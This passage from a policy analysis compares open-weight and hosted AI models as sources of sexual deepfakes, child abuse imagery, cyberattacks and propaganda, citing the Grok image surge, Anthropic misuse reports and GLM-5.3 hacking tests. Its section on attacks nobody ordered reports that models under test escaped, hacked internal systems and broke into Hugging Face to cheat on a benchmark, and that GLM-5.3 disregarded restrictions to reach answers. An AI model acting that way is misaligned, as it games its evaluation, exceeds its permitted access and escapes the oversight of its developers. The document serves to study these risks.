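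The count has since risen again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-made child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures cover only still images (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*, 2026).

The longer trend is less regular. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 14% more images and videos in 2025 than in 2024, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all still images. If the counts are comparable, still images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising sharply in 2026. Some offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have searched in different places. The IWF also probably undercounts, because its analysts label an image as AI-made only when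 its source or metadata shows it, and the best fakes now pass as photographs.

The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for these offenders, largely because no provider monitors how they are used. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark web forum. Some reproduced the likeness of known victims, which lets offenders make new images of people whose abuse ended years ago.

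Some of these forums ban members who try to use hosted models such as xAI's Grok, because they fear the provider could identify them. This is unusually good evidence that monitoring deters offenders, since it comes from their own discussions rather than from a company selling a service. But the discussions don't show what share of the images came from open-weight models.

Training data contributes to the problem. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images. Developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel found 3,226 suspected links to child abuse images, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and in August 2024 published a cleaned version.

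The suspected links made up fewer than one in a million of those in LAION's list. Thiel thought they probably had some influence on the models, but a model can also produce such images by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography, so removing illegal images from the training data is necessary but not enough. Thiel could investigate only because LAION had published its list, whereas outsiders can't check the training data of most closed image models.

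### Models made to depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 altered image models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share such models for anyone to download. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

They then labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight family. Of these, 2,083 depicted real people, and 96% of those depicted women. The 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models mostly showed people who work in film, television or music, but one model with the tag depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

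Hawkins and colleagues counted models rather than sexual images, and some people may have used the models for parody or fan art. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and 0.2% were tagged "nude". However, Civitai banned suggestive images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for. The count also leaves out privately shared models.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out. About 29% of the Flux variants depicted real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. This suggests a better open-weight model can add to the harm even when older ones are already available, although Civitai may also have been attracting more users at the time.

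### Grok on X

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added image editing to Grok's public account on the social network X, which xAI also owns. Users could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posted the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that people previously had to find a tool, upload a picture, make the image in private and publish it elsewhere. On X, a single public request replaced these steps. xAI had already shown some interest in sexual content by launching a "Spicy Mode" for Grok that August, as TechSpot reports.

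Requests for Grok images surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used two AI models to classify 525,000 of these images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

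The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, made a higher estimate. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over about 11 days, and used an AI tool to classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts: 12,995 sexualised images, and 101 that were likely of children. Scaling up gives:

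Sexualised images: 12,995/20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

Sexualised images of children: 101/20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Sampling error hardly affects the first figure. The second rests on only 101 images, so its range is wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of a sexualized image matters more than sampling error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH included people in swimwear and didn't look at the prompts, so the total includes invented people and users who asked for pictures of themselves. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million depicted real people without their consent, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

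X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 8 and 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of a sample of images from the last week of December showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok was also making far fewer images, so the total must have fallen more steeply than the share. Much of the drop seems to have come before the second announcement, so X had probably already changed what Grok would generate as well as who could request images.

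These limits applied only to Grok's account on X. Grok's own app and website kept producing much more explicit images, including full nudity. X was also slow to remove images Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online.

Abuse on X also continued at a lower level. Fontana and colleagues collected 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, including about 50,000 in which Grok made an image. In about 3% of those, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced one. This figure isn't comparable with CCDH's 65%, because CCDH counted any revealing image, whatever the user had asked for. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women, and perhaps a quarter were private individuals, though the software that sorted targets by public role was right only about half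 the time.

Just nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. X could presumably have prevented many of these by banning nine accounts.

Regulators moved more slowly than X. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission opened one early in the year, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. X restricted Grok long before any of the larger investigations could end in a penalty, so publicity and the threat of penalties were probably the main reasons it acted.

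### How the two compare

Grok's surge is the largest on record by volume. MrDeepFakes, one of the biggest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. But open-weight models may have produced more images in total, since most of their output goes unseen. If one in five of the 15 million downloads that Hawkins and colleagues counted led to a single sexual image, the total would be 3 million, which matches CCDH's estimate for Grok. Someone who downloads a model can make thousands of images with it.

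The figures for children are even harder to compare. CCDH's 23,000 is almost three times the IWF's count for all of 2025, but the two organisations counted different things. IWF analysts judged each of their 8,029 items against British criminal law, while CCDH extrapolated from images that a classifier labelled as sexualised, many of which may not have been criminal.

The most severe material seems to come mainly from open-weight models, at least for images of children. In January 2026 IWF analysts found 16 images on a dark-web forum that an offender claimed to have made with Grok. Three were criminal, all in Category C, the least severe class. One offender's images are weak evidence, and the IWF couldn't confirm that Grok had made them. Harm also depends on who sees an image. A fairly mild picture posted under a woman's own photograph, where her colleagues can see it, may hurt her more than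 an explicit one that stays on a stranger's computer.

As a hosted model, Grok was far easier to use than a downloadable one. It needed no installation, no special hardware and, at first, no payment, so it attracted many people who would probably never have set up a model themselves.

Hosted and downloadable models differ most in how far anyone could stop the harm. X cut Grok's public output within about a week of its first restriction. After the AI company Runway deleted its official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, other users posted copies. Hawkins and colleagues found that people were still downloading version 1.5 more than 3 million times a month.

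### Paid "nudify" services

Nudify services turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Many operators adapt an open-weight model and sell hosted access to it through a website or app, so customers need no more skill than Grok users did. Operators seldom reveal which models they use, but open weights suit them because most commercial image APIs refuse such requests.

Fontana and colleagues cite a study of 20 popular nudify sites, many of which targeted women, and another of 29 apps whose design and marketing encouraged abuse. In August 2024 the city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 sites that together had received 200 million visits in six months. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X goes well beyond Grok.

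A nudify service could screen photographs and ban users like any other host, but it earns its money from the abuse.

Children are among both the victims and the users. The IWF cites a survey in which 12% of British 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. Report Remove is a British service that helps children take down sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports involving pictures that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Not all of these fakes were made with AI, and greater awareness of the service could explain part of the rise.

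### Did open models cause the harm, and does hosting prevent it?

People made sexual fakes long before Stable Diffusion. An app called DeepNude appeared in 2019, and its creator withdrew it within days, but copies continued to circulate. So open-weight image models didn't create the demand or the first tools. (DeepNude did build on published research code, which means that openness in a broader sense had already played a part.)

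Open weights seem to have made the harm considerably worse. Making a reusable model of a particular victim requires altering the weights without supervision, and offenders say they choose open models because nobody can watch them. The rise in uploads after the release of Flux is further evidence. The case is strongest for child abuse imagery, where the law and the fear of arrest keep many offenders away from hosted services. It is weaker for fakes of adults and classmates. If every good image model had been closed, some of the people who make these fakes would have given up, while others would have moved to whichever host had the weakest rules.

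Hosting a model gives a company the means to prevent abuse, but the company has to choose to use them. OpenAI at first didn't let people edit photographs of real faces with DALL-E 2, its hosted image model. xAI had the same kind of control over Grok but set very weak rules. It let the public edit such photographs on a social network, and tightened the rules only after an international outcry, by which time users had made millions of images.

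### Controls that work under either form of access

Developers can filter training data whether or not they publish the weights. Stability AI removed most explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users complained, and some stayed with the earlier version. Filtering is less effective against sexual deepfakes than it might be against biological weapons, because pornography is easy to find and someone with the weights can train the model on it. Without that extra training, a filtered model still can't produce explicit images well, so jailbreaking a hosted version is less useful for making them.

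Testing is another option, but testers who try to make a model produce child abuse images may break the law. The IWF reports that Britain is changing its law so that approved organisations can run such tests before a release. InternetUA reports that Britain has also banned models adapted to make this material, and that developing one carries up to five years in prison. Police can use such a ban against an offender who works entirely offline, if they find the computer.

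Model-sharing sites considerably influence what is easy to find. Hugging Face forbade content published without the consent of the people in it, while Civitai's rules covered suggestive pictures but not the models that could make them. Hawkins and colleagues labelled a sample of model variants and found that about 4% of those on Hugging Face depicted real people, compared with 18% on Civitai. The sites attract different users, so the rules may explain only part of this gap. But Civitai strictly banned photorealistic models of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found none there.

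In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai banned all models of real people. By July, the news site 404 Media reported, users had copied more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made such models harder to find. MrDeepFakes also closed in May 2025, after a company stopped providing it with an essential service.

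App stores can act against hosted products and nudify apps, but not against a model on someone's own computer. Engadget reported that Apple and Google removed several nudify apps but left Grok in their stores throughout the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a later NBC News report that Apple had threatened to remove Grok. A private threat may have had some effect, but the stores treated a large company more leniently than small ones that offered much the same function.

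Social networks can remove sexual deepfakes whichever model made them. In a 2024 audit of X cited by Fontana and colleagues, researchers reported some sexual images as non-consensual and others as breaches of copyright. X promptly removed those reported for copyright but had removed none of the others after three weeks. In September 2026 Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

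## Cyberattacks and cyber defence with open and closed models

The evidence left by a break-in seldom shows which AI model, if any, the attacker used. Victims can recover the commands that ran on their computers, but a person or any of a dozen models could have written them. Most of what the public knows about AI-assisted hacking therefore comes from companies that host models and can read their users' requests.

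### Attackers who used Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. In a report that November, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of decisions in each intrusion. Claude also slowed the attackers by reporting false successes, such as passwords that didn't work.

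Anthropic's monitoring ended the campaign, but only after some of the attacks had succeeded. It isn't clear how many of the other targets escaped because of the bans and how many because the attacks failed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that state services, criminal gangs and individuals have all adopted the way of working that Anthropic documented in 2025. One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa.

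Other attackers wanted money. Anthropic suspects that they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One of them broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

Anthropic disrupted each operation, but often after the thefts. In one breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another case, attackers stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests arrived under a legitimate customer's name, so an identity check wouldn't have helped.

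Monitoring can be slow and still valuable, as long as banned users have no comparable model to switch to. Suppose an attacker robs one organisation every three days, or about 122 a year, and the provider takes three weeks to notice and ban them. By then the attacker has robbed seven organisations. If the attacker gives up after the ban, it prevents about 115 thefts that year. If the attacker instead spends a week setting up an open-weight model that works equally well, the ban prevents two or three.

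Logs are useful even when a ban fails. Anthropic could see whom the attackers planned to target, and it shared what it learned with authorities and other companies. If the attackers had run a model privately, nobody outside their group would have had this information.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. The company found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Tighter safeguards and narrower access may explain this, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

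### The thin record for open models

In August 2026 the security firm Dream, which sells cyber defence to governments, reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes the attackers' tools as open-source AI agents. But many open-source agents can run on a hosted model as easily as on a downloaded one, so the case is good evidence that attackers use free agent software but weaker evidence that they use open-weight models. Anthropic also found that publicly available agent software reproduces much of what the 2025 espionage group had built.

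Criminals are interested in open-weight models. In June 2026 a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2, Z.ai's newly released open-weight model, to help with hacking (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)). These discussions may take place long before any attack, or may never lead to one.

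The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much attribution depends on the model's developer. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but its first public account didn't name the source. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the source the following week. If the attacker had been a stranger running downloaded weights, no developer would have had records to check.

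### What GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 can do

Tests of hacking ability partly make up for the missing incident records, because they show what an attacker could do with an open-weight model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a criminal purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

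The comparison with Opus 4.6 matters because of the models known attackers have used. The cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its less restricted models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The 2025 espionage campaign took place months before Opus 4.6 existed, so since June 2026 anyone with the hardware has been able to download a model that is probably at least as good at hacking as the one used in that campaign.

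Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks, citing the model's hacking ability. Several organisations have since tested it, some on ExploitBench. That test gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and scores how far it gets toward a complete exploit for each.

In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, scored 57.2%. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and the newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to Baptista and Chen. Scores from different testers aren't strictly comparable, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)).

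In a direct comparison by Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%) (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If the attempts were independent, chance alone could easily produce a gap of six.

A 12% success rate understates the risk because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed more than 70% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model will fail on some flaws no matter how many attempts are made. If all the successes came from a third of the flaws, ten attempts at each flaw would almost always succeed within that third and never succeed on the rest.

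*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its tests, also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and this comparison makes its own product look better. Anthropic's threat report also shows that real attackers got a great deal of help from Claude models that had safeguards. The exact rate for GLM-5.3 matters little for people who have its weights, since they can remove the safeguards altogether.

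Other testers' results support Anthropic's view of the model's ability. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). "At least once" is a generous standard, because an attack completed on one try in ten counts the same as one completed every time. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

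In separate tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code memorized in training. Sometimes this gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. A model can't have memorized a company's private code, so scores on well-known programs may overstate how well it would do on private ones. This matters less for attacks on the many businesses that run well-known programs. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorization doesn't give GLM-5.3 a particular advantage over them in these scores.

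### Does logging hold attackers back?

In late June 2026 Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who has worked at Meta, argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 was more dangerous than Mythos, although Mythos was much better at hacking. Attackers could already open fake accounts with the providers of leading models and coax those models into helping. But every request left a record, so a provider that later discovered the attack could expose its targets, methods and goals. Saxe calls this risk of exposure "the cost of hiding in a panopticon" and thinks it had kept many attackers from making serious use of AI agents.

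GLM-5.2 removed that cost. Saxe estimates that an attacker could run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and expects criminals to sell access to such models as they already sell stolen passwords and malware. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, eight cost $576 a day, which is little compared with a corporate ransom. An attacker who rents chips leaves a payment trail with the cloud company, but the company wouldn't normally read the requests sent to the model.

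Anthropic's cases show that logging doesn't deter everyone. A Russian espionage group and several extortionists used Claude anyway, which exposed their operations. But provider records can't show how many others were deterred. The child abuse forums that ban members for using hosted models provide better evidence of deterrence.

Saxe's claim that logging deters attackers is plausible but untested. If logging had been holding them back, AI-assisted attacks should have risen after GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026, with little of the increase on hosted services. But hosted models and free agent software also improved that summer, so they could explain a rise too, and nobody can count the attacks run from private machines.

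Saxe thinks attackers will inevitably have capable agents, but he doesn't conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. He would instead give defenders and security companies much wider access to the best closed models, even if some attackers got in too. This proposal would undo some restrictions that advocates of controlled access want, although he bases it on their own point about monitoring. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seem to agree with part of his diagnosis. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their June warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI's hacking abilities from people with bad intentions.

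### A month without a known attack

Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter signed the open-weights letter, took the opposite view on 6 October in an article called "The cyber risk discourse is broken". GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model, and Lambert considered it roughly equal to Mythos Preview. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, there would have been more attacks but no disaster.

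Part of Lambert's argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) is that people who warned of disaster made a testable prediction. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos, and Anthropic, which said more cautiously that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Neither gave a date or a measure of the damage, so a month without major harm doesn't refute them.

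The absence of known cases is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how often investigators can identify the model used. Suppose they can identify it in 5% of serious attacks within the first month or so. If ten attackers had used GLM-5.3 successfully, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 50 attacks, the chance falls to about 8%. A month without a known case is therefore reasonable evidence against a large wave of attacks, but weak evidence against a handful. Anthropic took about two months to publicly report the 2025 espionage campaign after noticing it, even though it had the attackers' logs.

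Lambert's argument is stronger against the most extreme warnings, because people would have noticed if hackers had shut down power grids or payment systems in many countries, even if no one could identify the model the hackers used.

Some people had made a similar point about closed models. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and no catastrophe followed its launch (Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*). But OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 with filters and monitoring, so we can't infer from its launch what would have happened with an unmonitored model.

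By the end of October Lambert was less confident. That month developers and researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began calling it "Black October", and hackers stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert mostly stood by his article but wrote, "I'm nervous about it". He expected an expensive period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that.

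Both events are weak evidence about open weights. Disclosures rise when defenders use AI to look for flaws, so a record number could mean that software is becoming safer, provided people install the fixes. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, according to The Record (2026). A security executive told The Jerusalem Post (2026) that the only new element was that the thieves had hijacked an AI tool belonging to Binance.

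Lambert also gives a reason better exploits might not lead to many more attacks. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. But a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page and then profit from the files.

This reasoning works less well for models that help with every stage of an attack. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. A model that makes one step certain to succeed raises the overall chance to 12.5%, while a model that brings every step to 80% raises it to 41%. Anthropic's investigators think help across all the steps is the larger danger, because attackers in their cases used AI for nearly everything, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. Saxe agrees that no single task is holding most criminals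 back. If they're right, ExploitBench measures only part of the risk, and GLM-5.2's general ability to carry out long tasks may have mattered as much as GLM-5.3's better exploits.

### Open models in defence

Some of the best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from the Hugging Face break-in, when defenders used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse the attack records after a hosted model refused to do so. The attackers had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions and gained access to some of the company's datasets and credentials.

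Andrew Ng, who opposes restrictions on open models, sees this as a clear case of open weights making people safer. A closed model carried out the attack, guardrails stopped other closed models from helping the defenders, and an open model helped them (Ng, 2026, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*). The facts of this incident support him, although a provider could have prevented the refusal by approving Hugging Face as a defender in advance. That approval would not have met the need for confidentiality.

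GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models at hacking. It could still help read attack records, because that is easier than breaking into systems and because a weaker model that does the work is more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The same lack of refusals meant that it complied with all ten of CAISI's exploit tasks.

Graphistry, which makes software for investigating cyberattacks, told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend to people who wanted something close to a leading model for security work.

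Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in programs such as the Linux kernel. It argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software need such tools as much as large companies do. But Z.ai announced these discoveries before it published GLM-5.3's weights. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) also describes a Z.ai service that uses the model to scan code. A company can therefore give small teams much of this help without letting them download the model. The selected defenders who used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws, also without the weights.

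Having a model's weights probably helps defenders most when they have confidential data, face an emergency that leaves no time to apply for access, or can't get approval from an American provider. Nobody has measured how many defenders are in these situations. Attackers also have reasons to want a private copy, and they have already used pirated copies of security tools such as Cobalt Strike.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

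The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on a set of practice problems called ExploitGym. No malicious person was behind the attack. OpenAI said that the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, then broke in to get information that would help them cheat. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", described the main motive slightly differently, as learning how the test was scored, and found that about 700 agents had taken part.

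ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now* describes how, over many weeks, models that OpenAI was training escaped, hacked the company's internal systems and then reached Hugging Face. OpenAI had complete control of the weights throughout and every opportunity to monitor the models.

Restricting customers' access wouldn't have prevented this, because the models escaped from OpenAI's own tests and at least one had no customers yet. The usual comparison between open release and controlled access starts when a developer offers a model to the public, so it leaves out earlier harm. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights faces the same danger during training and testing.

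Accidents can happen with both open and closed models after release. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Irregular advises organisations to test how well a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom. No provider can correct such a fault in every copy of GLM-5.3, so each organisation that runs a copy has to find and contain the problem itself, and a small firm may lack the staff and records to notice it.

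## Propaganda, fraud and biological weapons

Developers choose which controls to build partly by predicting how people will misuse a model. Predictions about propaganda and fraud can now be checked against several years of cases. Nobody has publicly tied a biological attack to an AI model, so the evidence on biological weapons comes from tests.

### Misuse that OpenAI did not expect

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared automated disinformation, and the same fear shaped its plans for GPT-3. VentureBeat's *Propaganda as a service may be on the horizon* describes similar warnings from researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere. It also quotes Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, the group behind some early open-weight models, who doubted that releasing a model like GPT-3 would directly increase polarisation. In tests at CSET, GPT-3 was easier to steer when writing extreme headlines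 than neutral ones, and it was less reliable at longer stories in the style of a particular newspaper unless people helped.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that in less than two years the company had stopped "hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse GPT-3, for many purposes besides propaganda. Its examples include spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

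OpenAI's account is more convincing because its detection was designed mainly to catch misleading political content and malware, and so looked harder for propaganda than for medical spam. But OpenAI's reviews of products before launch may have kept propagandists away, and careful ones may have escaped notice. OpenAI also gave no counts for each kind of misuse.

OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. Because it could see users' requests, OpenAI learned from a trial of longer answers that the cap hardly affected how often people broke the rules, and it came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading material were the greater danger.

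### Operations that lost their accounts

In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients. The service used Claude to decide when each account should like, share or comment on a post, and what the account should write.

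OpenAI said its models hadn't meaningfully increased the audience of any of the five operations. Anthropic found no post that went viral, though the fake accounts had interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. Both companies have an incentive to report that they caught the abuse before it did much damage.

OpenAI's monitoring missed a cruder operation, in which a program called AkiraBot sent advertisements for dubious search-ranking services to about 80,000 small business websites. AkiraBot used OpenAI's API to write a different message for each site, which helped the messages get past spam filters. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* reports that this went on for four months before the security firm SentinelOne alerted OpenAI, which closed the account.

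AkiraBot used GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Open-weight models that run on an ordinary computer could have written the same advertisements, so the ban may have done little more than delay the spammers. They would have had many models to choose from. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 online repositories of open-weight models with modified safeguards. Its tests included requests for election disinformation and help with crime. Unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of the unsafe requests, and modified models complied with far more.

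These numbers show that banned users can switch easily, but they don't measure how many do. Measuring displacement would require following a group of banned users, which no public study seems to have done.

### CopyCop's own models

The operators of CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, are the best-documented propagandists with their own model. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the network with support from the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The network at one time published over 19,000 articles a month, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. Many were real news stories that a language model had rewritten with a pro-Russian slant.

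Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network now very likely generates its text on its own servers, probably using one of two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Dougan has spoken publicly about using such a model, and in a French television interview his screen showed software for running models locally. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers.

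This looks like displacement, but there is no evidence that a ban caused it. In January 2025 Dougan complained that Western models were too biased to promote Russian news, and he asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain one on. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in December 2024, it said the group had built its own server to avoid foreign web hosts that would block it. Dougan and his backers seem to have expected Western services to obstruct them. If so, controlled access may have led them to use open weights before any provider closed an account.

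The move caused problems for CopyCop, because altering a model to stop it refusing can also make it worse at following instructions. The operators struggled to get text in the format their websites needed, and some articles appeared with the model's comments to its user still attached. One article presented as an exclusive ended with a note that "the tone is objective and factual". Such mistakes help investigators identify the sites, but they didn't stop the network from growing. It set up more than 300 websites in 2025, including some in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which it had never used before. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since Llama 3, so switching to them probably causes fewer problems now.

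### Did AI give propaganda a larger audience?

AI saved CopyCop a lot of labour. If one person can rewrite 20 articles a day and works 22 days a month, rewriting 19,000 articles in a month would take about 43 people.

The rewritten articles seem to have attracted few readers by themselves. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future identified in April 2025, only six had carried CopyCop's own false stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news, which made them look like real outlets until the operators needed them. The false stories that spread relied on forged documents, fake witnesses, deepfake videos and, above all, pro-Russian influencers who already had an audience. Volume alone doesn't explain CopyCop's success, since another Russian network, Portal Kombat, probably publishes more.

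Researchers often rate influence operations on a "breakout scale" from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for those that provoke a change in policy or a call for violence. In 2024, OpenAI reported five operations and rated none of them above 2. Recorded Future says that CopyCop's stories routinely reach 3 or 4, meaning they spread among real users on several platforms or get into mainstream media. Some have reached 5 because celebrities repeated them.

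State support and friendly influencers contributed much more to this reach than open weights did. But CopyCop's deepfake videos were also AI content, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the influencers who shared them. Automated propaganda has become as cheap to produce as people feared, but so far its effects have mostly been smaller than they expected.

### Fraud

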